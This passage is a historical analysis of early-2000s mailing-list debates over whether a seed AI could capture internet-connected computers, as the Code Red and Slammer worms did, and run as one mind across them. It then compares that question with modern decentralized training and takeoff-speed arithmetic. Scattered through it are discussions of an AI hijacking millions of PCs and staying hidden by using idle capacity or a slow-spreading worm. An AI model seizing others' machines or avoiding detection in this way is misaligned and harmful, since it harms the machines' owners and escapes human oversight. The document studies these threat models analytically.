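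His total for the internet is far too high, because ten billion machines would have been more than one for every person alive. But whatever the total, the AI would need 10¹⁶ divided by 10⁹, or ten million machines. The world had roughly half a billion PCs in 2001, so the AI would have needed about one in fifty, which is harder than one in a thousand but still possible. Bradbury also pointed out that ten million machines would give the AI only one human's worth of computing power. It would have none to spare for testing altered copies of itself.

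Yudkowsky conceded that he would not want to develop an AI on the internet, but he did not think firewalls would be much of an obstacle to a mature one. Rogers disagreed with him about almost everything else in the thread but agreed about this. He thought some firewalls would probably keep out even an AI, but called them "largely irrelevant" because an AI could ignore the well-protected computers and still find enough others. His objection was that the stolen machines would communicate too slowly to be useful. His concession is valuable because firewalls would have given him an easy second argument.

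### Code Red and Slammer

Two worms soon provided measurements. Code Red struck less than two months after Yudkowsky's message, and Slammer the year after next.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 |
| Computers infected | About 359,000 | 67,000 to 75,000 |
| Time taken | Under 14 hours | About 10 minutes |
| Early doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
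| Size of the program | About 4 kilobytes | 376 bytes |

The total for Code Red comes from David Moore of the Cooperative Association for Internet Data Analysis, a research group in San Diego. In Scientific American's *Code Red*, he also said that the worm infected more than 2,000 new computers a minute at its peak. It started slowly, taking several hours to infect its first 10,000, according to Science News. The same group measured Slammer, and Henson (2004), in *The emergence of AI*, passed on a press report of its findings to the Extropians' later list, extropy-chat. Within ten minutes, Slammer had scanned 3.6 billion of the internet's roughly 4 billion addresses. Six months earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw Slammer used, but tens of thousands of servers still didn't have it.

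So Rogers and Yudkowsky were right that an attacker could take a great many computers without getting past serious defences, but neither worm took enough for Bradbury's AI. At his figure of 10⁹ operations per second for each machine, Code Red's computers could perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in total. This is more than Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain, but Bradbury's estimate is 28 times Code Red's total. Slammer's computers could perform about 7 × 10¹³, a little below Moravec's estimate.

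*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) used data from Code Red to model how later, more ambitious worms might spread. It estimated that a slow worm, which would be much harder to notice, could arguably take over more than ten million computers. Bradbury's AI happens to need ten million, but the paper's estimate was an extrapolation, and nobody had observed such a worm.

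An AI would have had good reason to prefer a worm that spread slowly. Slammer shut down cash machines and delayed flights, and at its height about half of all internet traffic failed to arrive. A worm that spread like Slammer would have drawn worldwide attention and blocked the connections the AI needed to think. In 1996, Clemmensen had suggested that an AI might stay hidden by using only idle capacity.

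The worms were also tiny. Slammer fitted into a single packet of internet traffic, and a 56-kilobit modem could send it in a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky estimated that the genetic information specifying a brain amounts to 5 megabytes, about 13,000 times the size of Slammer. A program that size would take twelve minutes to send over the same modem, or about 450 years if the AI also had to send one byte for each of the brain's hundred trillion synapses. An AI could avoid this problem by using a small program to take over the computers and then giving each a small part of the work, but it could not copy a whole mind from one home PC to the next as a worm copies itself. Henson concluded more modestly from the figures that Code Red might have been slow enough for people to do something about it.

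### Could anyone defend the network?

Leitl repeatedly argued that securing badly protected computers would slow down an AI that depended on them for its first gains. In September 2000, he admitted that nobody could completely stop people from writing AIs, but he wanted severe penalties to deter them and systems that would detect a worm early and cut it off. He was also prepared to drop a nuclear bomb on a laboratory that posed a convincing threat. In April 2002, during an argument about hidden software in the file-sharing program Kazaa, he wrote that a serious group could already take over more than 80% of the world's networked hardware, but he gave no evidence for the figure. He thought people were very probably safe for the time being. He still wanted to limit the computers available to a young AI, because the AI would use its first computers to get more, and he complained that nobody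 cared.

Bradbury was not too worried while most people used dial-up, but expected to worry more as broadband spread. Yudkowsky wrote in May 2002 that no human programmer could protect a network against a seed AI, because humans do not write flawless code. Sandberg replied that an AI probably wouldn't write flawless code either. He added that protecting a computer is a much narrower problem than being a seed AI, so moderately clever software might do it well. He thought the defences only had to be good enough and common enough that a small AI would be unlikely to get through, and compared them to termites, which resist disease better in groups than alone.

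Sandberg's reply is convincing if the defenders have AI tools nearly as good as the attacker's, but less so if one AI is far ahead of everything else, as Yudkowsky expected. Somebody also has to install the defences, and Slammer showed how slowly people did that. Finney was more pessimistic than Sandberg after reading the paper by Staniford and colleagues. He thought it was impractical to protect hundreds of millions of computers, many of them owned by people who would never notice an infection. He argued that engineers should assume attackers will capture millions of machines, and design a network that keeps working anyway. He expected a worm to crash the internet within a few years, which did not happen.

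Some contributors to LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, continued to assume that an AI would find spare computing power on the internet, often by hacking millions of home PCs. They reasoned that a program as clever as a human on one machine could be much cleverer with even a small fraction of the world's computers. Others objected, much as Sandberg had, that the owners might notice and that people hunting for the AI would have automated tools of their own. For a long time nobody had an AI to test the idea with, but Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, have now built a worm that runs language models on the computers it captures.

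## Could a single AI run well across the internet?

An AI that captured millions of computers would still have to make them work as a single mind, and Rogers did not believe it could. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on the Extropians list from 27 May to 2 June 2001, and Finney and Goertzel joined in. They disagreed about how much delay a mind can tolerate between its parts. Engineers have since measured this for one kind of AI by training large neural networks over the internet.

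### Rogers's objection

Rogers (2001), in *AI over the Internet*, began with Yudkowsky's claim that the internet already had enough computing power for transhumanity. He was baffled that so many knowledgeable people accepted this. The combined speed of the world's processors matters only if they can all work on the same problem. Rogers thought that slow connections with long delays ruled this out for a large share of algorithms and for essentially every plausible design of AI. He expected most problems to run slower once spread over the internet.

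He named protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes its shape, as a problem that the whole internet arguably could not solve in practice. This proved a poor example, because Folding@home, a volunteer project started the previous autumn, had replaced one long simulation of a folding protein with many short ones that home PCs could run separately. At its peak, the project performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Its organisers had adapted their method to suit the network, and Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to adapt its own mind in roughly the same way.

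Rogers thought a "basement AI" was far more realistic for the next several years. It would run on a local cluster and grow as its owners added machines nearby, but it could not take over the internet.

Yudkowsky replied that a seed AI would find the problem much easier than people do. He suggested that creatures that had evolved to write code would think it impossible to turn trillions of incoming photons into a picture of solid objects, which humans do without effort. He argued that if a human could write distributed code even in theory, a mature seed AI that had developed on a Beowulf cluster should be able to adapt itself to the internet fairly easily.

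Rogers thought this missed the point, because an AI might successfully adapt to the internet and still end up less capable than before. Adding computers to a distributed system improves its performance only up to a peak, after which adding more makes it worse. The peak comes earlier when the network is slow or the problem is complex, and he expected an AI on the internet to reach it very early. A seed AI could work this out and would probably stay where it was. He asked Yudkowsky to explain, "without invoking magic", how intelligence gets around a limit that one can prove with pencil and paper.

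### Large slow thoughts and small fast ones

Yudkowsky answered in terms of a ratio he called S:

S = (time for a message to get from one processor to another) ÷ (time for one processor step)

When S is 1, a processor can get a result from another almost at once, but when S is a million, it needs a million steps of other work to stay busy while it waits. In a later message, Yudkowsky tentatively credited the measure to Sandberg. He may have come across it in Sandberg's article on the physical limits of enormous computers, which Hanson (1999) had announced to the Extropians in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*.

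In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg later gave figures for the same ratio. Signals take between a few and 100 milliseconds to cross the human brain, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so S is between 0.1 and 10. Within a single microprocessor, S is about 0.3.

A message sent over the internet to a distant computer might take 100 milliseconds. A 1-gigahertz processor takes a billion steps a second, so it could run 10⁸ steps while it waits. Better cables cannot reduce this delay much over long distances, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre of optical fibre, or about 100 milliseconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres to the other side of the Earth. A faster processor could fit even more steps into the same delay.

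But S was also high in Rogers's basement cluster. A message between two PCs in a Beowulf cluster took perhaps a tenth of a millisecond, which makes S about 100,000. An AI that ran well on Rogers's cluster would already have to be very unlike a brain in this respect. Rogers therefore needed to explain why an AI could tolerate a delay of 100,000 steps but not one of 100 million.

Yudkowsky accepted that the internet would slow down a human brain, but he thought a seed AI could change the way it thinks. It would split off many independent pieces of work and collect the results a second, a minute or an hour later. Its largest fast thought would be no larger than before, but it could also have very large slow thoughts, or a huge number of small fast ones. For instance, an AI looking for a mathematical proof might send a million possible lemmas to a million PCs, but it could not spread a single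 argument across them if each step depended on the one just finished on another PC. A high S means that the pieces of such a mind are isolated for millions or trillions of steps. Yudkowsky wrote that it does not measure how much this isolation hinders the mind "at the *cognitive* level".

Sandberg's later article describes much the same arrangement. He notes that a large system can consist of smaller ones that are each synchronised internally and exchange messages on a slower timescale.

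### Finney's circle

Finney thought the only correct answer was that nobody knew. He agreed with Rogers that few problems are suited to running across the internet, and with Yudkowsky that someone might still design a mind that was. No existing AI method came anywhere near human level, so he thought those methods were a poor guide to what a future AI could do.

Finney also pointed out that Yudkowsky's plan may be circular. The AI may need the internet's computers to become superhuman, but it may need to be superhuman to redesign itself for the internet. He saw a possible way out if the AI needed superhuman ability only in software design. An "idiot savant super-coder" might then manage the redesign while remaining mediocre at everything else.

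Yudkowsky replied that if the AI were caught in the circle, the Singularity would have to wait until someone could buy a large enough supercomputer. He thought this unlikely because he expected software to be the main constraint. If the software improved smoothly, the AI would be able to take off with the internet's help a month or two before it could on the fastest supercomputer. After another month or two, it could take off on whatever hardware its programmers had used. He still thought it worth saving those months, since ten million people might die during them.

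He gave no evidence for the month or two. But the message shows that his forecast did not depend much on winning this argument, because capturing the internet would bring a takeoff forward but was not necessary for one.

Rogers replied early the next morning with a rule for distributed systems, "scalability, integrity, stability -- pick any two". Integrity means that every part of the system works from the same correct data, and stability means that the system keeps running. He assumed an AI needs both, so it would have to give up scalability. He conceded that an AI could in theory grow very slowly over the internet, where a task that took a basement cluster a day might take years. But he expected an AI on better hardware to overtake it, probably without anyone noticing. He added that he had never seen the Extropians discuss the subject before.

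### Webmind and Webworld

Goertzel had tried to build something like this. According to *Webmind's Digital Environment*, by Goertzel and Goertzel, he had programmed a Cray supercomputer in Nevada and had access to a Connection Machine in Australia. The Cray's processors all had to do the same thing at once, and the Connection Machine was awkward to program and not much faster than a network of good PCs, so he settled on ordinary networked computers.

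Webmind consisted of nodes, small bundles of data and program that acted on other nodes through links. A running system could have millions of nodes of each type. Links worked the same way within a computer and between computers, but those between computers were slower because messages had to cross the network. The manuscript uses the slogan "Many machines, one mind" in its enthusiastic description of this design.

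On the mailing list, Goertzel was more careful. He was nearly certain that some parts of a digital mind would run very well across the internet and that others would not, and he sorted them by the connection they need:

| Connection | Suitable work |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer or a tight cluster | Conversation, perception and action in real time, and the kinds of logical thinking that go one step after another |
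| The internet, with a fast and permanent link | Learning procedures: remote computers "breed" candidate procedures and consult a central server to judge how good they are |
| The internet, by modem | Tuning the system's settings: remote computers search its log files for better values |

Goertzel's team had designed a framework called Webworld to do the internet work in support of Webmind, but had built only a crude prototype. He therefore based his sorting on designing such a system in detail, not on measurements of a working one.

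Robert Wasley, another list member, asked why there had to be a single AI and suggested dividing problems among several independent systems with different jobs. Goertzel answered that if the systems kept learning from one another, they would to some extent be lobes of one brain. A group of programs that exchange results once an hour has the same high S whether it is called one AI or several.

### Amdahl's law and the peak

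Yudkowsky took Goertzel's list as support. He thought Rogers was picturing an AI as one big algorithm, such as a search tree or a neural network. A real AI would combine many algorithms and could rewrite any that scaled badly. Only thoughts that inherently need a low S would have to stay in one place.

Rogers replied on 2 June that an organised set of algorithms is itself an algorithm. He expected every AI to have strong "data inter-dependency", with each part constantly needing the latest results from the others. Moving the independent work elsewhere would not help much, because the remaining work would still limit the overall speed. Copying the data to distant computers would not solve the problem either, because the AI would have to keep all the copies consistent as they changed.

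He named Amdahl's law as the reason. Suppose a fraction p of a task can run on many computers at once and the rest must run on one. With N computers,

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If p is 0.95, ten computers finish the task 6.9 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish it 16.8 times as fast. As the number of computers grows, p/N approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/0.05, or 20, so even ten million stolen PCs would be less than 20 times as fast as one.

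Amdahl's law gives a ceiling but no peak, since an extra computer never makes things worse. The peak appears when communication takes time as well. Suppose each additional computer adds a fixed amount c, as a fraction of the time one computer would need for the whole task:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N + cN)

The speedup is now greatest when N is the square root of p/c. The table keeps p at 0.95 and compares a fast network, where c is a millionth, with one a thousand times slower.

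| Computers | Free communication | Fast network | Slow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 0.1 |

Performance peaks at about 1,000 computers on the fast network and at 31 on the slow one, where 1,000 computers do worse than one. This is the effect Rogers had described, and an AI could not change it by being more intelligent.

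An intelligent AI might be able to change p and c, however, because both depend on the algorithm as well as the network. Rogers had no figures for either because nobody knew what algorithm an AI would use. The formula also describes a single fixed task. An AI that used its extra computers to work on more tasks at once, as Yudkowsky proposed with his small fast thoughts, would not be limited by the ceiling of 20.

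Rogers expected an AI's core to take fewer than 50,000 lines of code, with vast structures growing out of many simple units. Today's large neural networks fit that description much better than Yudkowsky's hand-designed modules do, so they are a fair test of whether Rogers was also right about distribution.

### Moving a neural network

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers set during training. The processors work through a batch of text, calculate how to change each parameter to improve the network's predictions (the gradient), make the change, and go on to the next batch. They repeat this many thousands of times. The simplest way to train across several sites is to give each one a copy of the network and a share of every batch. The sites then have to combine their gradients before any of them can start the next batch, which is a very strong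 form of the data interdependence Rogers described.

S measures only delay, but here the amount of data matters more. A neural network with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹² bits. A 400-gigabit link in a data centre can send that in 4 seconds. A home connection at 100 megabits per second needs about 4.4 hours (16,000 seconds), and a 56-kilobit modem from 2001 would have needed about eleven months. If each batch took 5 seconds to process, computers on the home connection would be idle more than 99.9% of the time.

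Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, did this calculation for a network the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each update would take 8 days. Training required about 235,000 updates, so it would take about 5,000 years. DeepSeek did it in a data centre in under two months, about 30,000 times as fast. At that ratio, a day's work on the cluster would take about 80 years over the internet, so Rogers's "years" was somewhat optimistic.

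Even this assumes that nobody switches off a computer. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, point out that standard training software fixes its list of machines at the start. If one goes offline while the others are exchanging data, the whole job stops and must restart from its last saved copy.

### Talking less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way around much of this in 2023. Their method, DiLoCo, lets each site train alone for a while before it communicates:

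1. All M sites start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps and ends with slightly different parameters, θₘ.
3. Each site works out how far it has moved, θ − θₘ, and the sites average these differences.
4. They treat the average as one big gradient, use it to update θ, and start again from the new θ.

The sites now communicate once every H steps, so the total traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that H can be as high as 500 with only a small loss of performance. Apparently the copies stay similar enough over a few hundred steps for their average to remain useful.

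The sites can also send less data each time. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) send only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers, using 12 bits for each one's position and 2 for its value. Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to later updates. At that rate, an update for the 100-billion-parameter network shrinks from 200 gigabytes to 2.7, which the home connection can send in under four minutes.

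Rogers's communication problem remains, because every site in this scheme downloads every other site's update. With twenty sites and the same home connection, the downloads for one round would take over an hour, and doubling the number of sites would about double the time. A different design avoids this by having a central computer average the updates and send back one result, but that computer needs a very good connection.

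*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a version in which sites don't wait for one another. The central computer merges each part of the model once a minimum number of sites have reported, and slow or broken sites catch up later. The team frames this as a choice between consistency, availability and tolerance of bad connections, which is close to Rogers's "pick any two". The new method gives up some of the consistency that conventional training puts first. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a single synchronised system did useful work 40% of the time. Splitting it into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%.

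Rogers was right that there was a choice to make, but wrong to assume that an AI could never sacrifice integrity. A neural network can learn quite well even when its copies disagree, within limits. When Avraham and colleagues tested a small model, it learned worse once fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in each round of averaging.

### The runs of 2025 and 2026

The largest training run over the internet so far is Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues reported in March 2026. Anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips could join, and an automatic scoring system rejected poor or copied work. An average of 17 sites contributed at a time. The sites repeatedly computed for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging and applying updates, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, a late-2024 run with a much smaller model.

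A 1-gigahertz processor performs more than a trillion steps in twenty minutes. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote of packets of mind isolated for "trillions of ticks", which is about the level of isolation at which this method works.

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B under conditions closer to the internet of the early scenarios. They used 330 machines, mostly consumer graphics cards, and over 40 days machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The team split the model into seven stages so that no card had to hold all of it, and compressed the data passed between stages about a hundredfold. Lightweight programs directed work towards faster machines and around failed ones. Per unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as data-centre chips would have.

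The table estimates each training run's total computation using the usual rule of six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of training text. It compares each run with Grok 4, xAI's model of July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Sites or machines | Efficiency | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
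| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 | Busy 82% of the time | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times as many |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 on average | Busy 94.5% of the time | 5 × 10²³ | 1,000 times as many |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 | 63% of data-centre chips | 3 × 10²² | 20,000 times as many |

The gap to the newest models is probably wider, since Grok 4 is more than a year old. Covenant-72B scores 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. Scale alone doesn't guarantee a score that high. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet in 2025, scored 24.2% after 1.2 trillion tokens, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

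Training runs over the internet have been growing about twentyfold a year, and the largest data-centre runs about fivefold. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but it doubts that internet projects can gather enough hardware this decade. It thinks slow connections are a lesser problem. Adding sites does reduce the quality of the learning, and going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued to 10,000 sites, which is a long way to extrapolate from eight, they would need six times as much computing as one data centre for the same result. They would still do the work of roughly 1,700 perfectly connected sites, so this estimate shows no sign of Rogers's peak at that scale.

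Goertzel's list has held up better than either man's general claim. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. The attempts are independent, so distant computers can make them while a central group of machines updates the model. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way in 2025. The method is much like Goertzel's plan to breed procedures on remote computers, and it counts against Rogers's last argument, that work that is easy to send elsewhere has almost no effect on the core of the AI.

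### Basement clusters and private cables

Rogers predicted that a well-designed basement cluster would beat an AI on the internet by any useful measure, and on the whole it still does. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. The foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses eleven racks of servers for about three months and 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Marin is not a frontier model, but its run uses nearly six times as much computing as Covenant-72B took.

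But Marin also has nearly six times as many chips, with 792 in its racks compared to about 135 at a time for Covenant-72B. The internet run is smaller mainly because fewer people contributed good hardware, and only slightly because of the delays Rogers worried about. Each of its sites was also a basement cluster, with eight of the best chips available and fast links between them. The internet carried only occasional messages between clusters.

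Large companies also spread their training over several sites, though not over the public internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate development from training over the internet. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that by November 2026, limits on power and cooling were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres.

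Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a much larger training run across 23 American sites linked by 4,800 kilometres of private fibre. A signal would take 24 milliseconds to travel the network, or 24 million steps of a 1-gigahertz processor. This delay hardly matters, because each batch takes about 5 seconds to process and the sites need to communicate only once per batch. The delay should be compared with the time a site can usefully work alone, which S leaves out. The capacity of the links matters far more. Epoch AI's design needs 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second between neighbouring sites, 60 million times as much as the home connection. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the price of the data centres. A company could pay for that, but an AI running on other people's PCs would have to use the connections they already have.

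Rogers's peak exists, even inside a data centre, but he placed it much too early because he assumed the algorithm was fixed. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between chips begins to limit training beyond 2 × 10²⁸ operations, about 40 times the number used to train Grok 4, and that delays alone form a "latency wall" at 2 × 10³¹. Larger batches might raise both limits.

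Yudkowsky's large, slow thoughts are also possible in practice. BigScience's *Petals* splits a trained model among volunteers' computers, each of which holds a few of its layers. A model with 70 billion parameters produces up to six tokens a second this way, which is enough for a conversation but slow by data-centre standards. The model doesn't need a new design to run like this.

Human programmers have broken Finney's circle. It took them until 2023 to find a good way to train across slow links, but they did it without a superhuman AI's help. They have also published the methods and, in Agora's case, the code. An AI training a successor over the internet today would not have to invent a method, but it would have to find thousands of computers with good graphics chips.

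## Why did these assumptions imply a takeoff of hours or weeks?

Yudkowsky's forecasts of a takeoff of hours or weeks came mostly from an argument about feedback, which he worked out in 1998 in reply to Max More. A program that improves its own code becomes better at improving code. The speed of this process depends on how large each improvement is and what the program has to wait for before making the next one. Existing computers matter because the program doesn't have to wait for a factory to build them. But the stolen computers alone cannot explain his forecasts, since he thought capturing the internet would bring a takeoff forward by only a month or two.

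### Intelligence, efficiency and power

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky related an AI's intelligence to its efficiency and its raw computing power ("power"). A more intelligent AI can in turn write more efficient code, though he did not say how much more efficient.

An AI can't get more power just by thinking harder. In the short term, Yudkowsky wrote, power stays constant or has a definite maximum, "even if that maximum is the entire Internet". After that it grows over months, as manufacturers sell better chips, until the AI is clever enough to improve the technology itself. A takeoff that lasts days therefore has to run on a loop between the other two quantities:

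1. The AI rewrites some of its code and becomes more efficient.
2. It is now more intelligent on the same hardware.
3. It uses the extra intelligence to find another improvement.

Yudkowsky said that an AI had "bottlenecked" if each improvement led only to a much smaller one, so that self-improvement died out. He thought the AI might still get past the bottleneck by brute force, searching ten times as widely and taking ten times as long, but he doubted that this would help if the problem lay deep in its architecture.

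He called the opposite condition the "Transcend Point". Past it, each gain in intelligence produces enough extra efficiency to bring another gain at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going. The later "Singularity Point" is when the AI can also increase its power, for example by designing better circuits or helping develop nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would reach the Transcend Point when it understood its own architecture. Before that, it could only refine the abilities its programmers had given it. Eurisko never got past this stage because it could not program itself to handle new domains. After the Transcend Point, the AI could write new abilities, and he expected no further bottleneck before superintelligence. He attached "no great force" to this guess.

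### Adding up the gains

The essay contains no equations, but a simple series reproduces its reasoning. Suppose the AI makes an initial gain in intelligence, g, and every gain leads to another one k times as large. After n rounds the total is

g + kg + k²g + … + kⁿ⁻¹g

When k is below 1, the total approaches g/(1 − k) and stops there. When k is 1 or more, it grows without limit.

| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
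|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0g | 2.0g | 2g |
| 0.9 | 6.5g | 9.9g | 10g |
| 0.99 | 9.6g | 39.5g | 100g |
| 1 | 10g | 50g | No limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9g | 1,164g | No limit |

A bottleneck corresponds to a k well below 1, and the Transcend Point to a k of 1. After ten rounds, an AI with a k of 0.99 has gained almost as much as one with a k of 1, so its programmers would have trouble telling which one they had.

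Suppose somebody gives the AI a thousand more computers. The initial gain is larger, so the AI ends up more intelligent than it would have been. But if k is 0.5 and stays there, the total gain is still only twice the initial gain. A single addition of hardware raises the level at which the AI stalls but does not by itself prevent the stall.

It might if k depends on the amount of hardware, as Yudkowsky's minimum level of computing power implies. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) made the idea more precise by comparing an AI to the first nuclear reactor. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Adding identical uranium bricks raised k because a neutron then had more chances to hit an atom before it escaped. Similarly, an AI with more hardware might get more out of every improvement to its code, and enough hardware might raise k from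 below 1 to above 1. Yudkowsky saw very little hope of working out how likely this was.

The series also doesn't specify how long each round takes. *Why AI may not foom*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the nuclear comparison reveals little about how long self-improvement would take. That's true, but the reactor does show how much delays affect the speed of growth. With k at 1.0006, Fermi's reactor doubled its output every two minutes, because it depended on a small share of neutrons that arrived late. If it had reached the same k without them, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

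Existing hardware makes a hard takeoff possible mainly by removing the long delay for an AI, which is the wait for new chips. If k is 1.1, the gains double about every seven rounds. That takes about seven hours if each round is an hour of rewriting, but about eleven years if each round has to wait eighteen months for new processors. In the fast scenario of his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky describes an AI that rewrites its software, or buys or steals much more hardware, "without the need to build new chip factories first".

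### The wasteful AI and the lean one

Yudkowsky's guess that a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the brain's computing power shows how the three quantities interact. In a rough calculation, the AI's capacity is its computing power multiplied by its efficiency, with the brain's efficiency set at 1. Yudkowsky did not claim that intelligence is proportional to this product, so the numbers only illustrate his argument.

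| | Power, in brains | Efficiency | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful AI at first | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Wasteful AI once it matches the brain's efficiency | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Lean AI at first | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Lean AI after three doublings of power | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |

The wasteful AI starts out using all of its hardware to produce something "crude and almost unconscious". Matching the brain's efficiency frees 99% of that hardware, which the AI can use to write still more efficient code, freeing more hardware. Yudkowsky expected that by the time the AI had used up the freed hardware, it would be able to create nanotechnology and build its own computers.

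This is the hardware overhang argument, made years before the term existed. The AI's programmers wrote such inefficient code that they supplied a hundred times more computing power than good code would need. The spare hardware is already in the AI's own machine, so the AI does not have to steal any or adapt to a slow network.

The lean AI has better programmers, so it may have no easy improvements left to find, and Yudkowsky assumed that it couldn't get more hardware. It might then stay at human level through two or three doublings of computing power, which would take three to four and a half years at the usual rate of one every eighteen months. He did not explain his upper limit of ten years, but ten years at that rate would multiply its hardware about a hundredfold, which happens to match the reserve the wasteful AI started with.

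The worse program takes off faster only if neither AI can get more computers. In 1998 the lean AI would have used all the computing power on the internet and had no room to expand. By 2018, on Yudkowsky's figures, the internet would have 10,000 times as much computing power as the lean AI needed. If both AIs could use all of it, the lean one would have a capacity of 10,000, compared to 1,000 for a wasteful one that had caught up with the brain. The speed of the takeoff therefore depends on the gap between the hardware an AI needs and the hardware it can get, and wasteful code is only one way to create that gap.

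More's objection gave Yudkowsky another reason to take the stall seriously. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be a bottleneck for every kind of mind. He admitted that anyone guessing where AIs would stall "could do worse" than to pick the human level. But he replied that human brains are wired by the genes, through a much simpler process than human thought, so the human level shows where that process stopped, not where a mind that edits itself would.

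Yudkowsky also thought that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human. He imagined merging the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have a million moves checked in a fraction of a second. An AI programmer would have the same kind of advantage when it worked on its own code. He therefore expected a bottleneck somewhere below human level, followed by a "sharp snap upwards" that quickly took the AI past human level. The chess example is a good reason to doubt that an AI would stop exactly at human level in everything, but it is much weaker evidence against the AI stopping a little above that level.

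### Thirty-six months to infinity

The best-known picture of a runaway AI from this period instead has computers designing faster computers. It comes from the essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which Yudkowsky (1996) announced to the Extropians in *Sites* in November 1996. Two days earlier, he had given them a four-line version in reply to Hanson, who had suggested that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that "recursive Moore's Law" would outpace any such increase in difficulty.

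Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted the argument at length. Researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Once human-level AIs do the research, they also take two years to double it, but then they think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The total is four years. When Hixson repeated the sum in August 2001, the first doubling took eighteen months:

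18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 ÷ (1 − ½) = 36 months

Hixson counted from March 2001 and concluded that the curve would become vertical in March 2004.

The problem is that the later doublings leave almost no time to build the hardware. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about a day of the thirty-six months remains. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast, 90 seconds remain, and the next doubling has to take 45 seconds. In that time somebody must design, manufacture and install the new chips. Faster thinking shortens only the design work, unless the factories speed up just as much.

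Hanson also objected that if the rate of progress depended on how much thinking all of humanity did, computers should have improved whenever the population grew, but for most of history there had been no progress in computers. If it depended on the number of computer researchers, doubling their number should double the rate, which he did not expect.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same day, saying that he had meant the sum as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument, and that it did not describe a plausible situation. He told Hixson it was "a metaphor, not a projection", and pointed out that the clock would not start until human-equivalent AIs were doing the research. If they were, he thought the curve would probably become vertical after "a couple of weeks, not a couple of years", because better software and the "absorption of additional hardware" would be enough.

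He thought the famous sum was too slow, and hardware explains most of the difference. In the sum, the AI waits for new chips at every step, whereas in the forecast of a couple of weeks it improves its software and moves onto existing chips.

### Forecasts from one hour to a year

Yudkowsky made several forecasts between 1998 and 2001. They are more consistent than they look because they start and end at different points.

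| Date | Starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | An AI with transhuman scientific ability | The Singularity between one hour and one year later |
| October 1999 | A seed AI breaks through its bottleneck at 9 a.m. | The Singularity at 2 p.m. |
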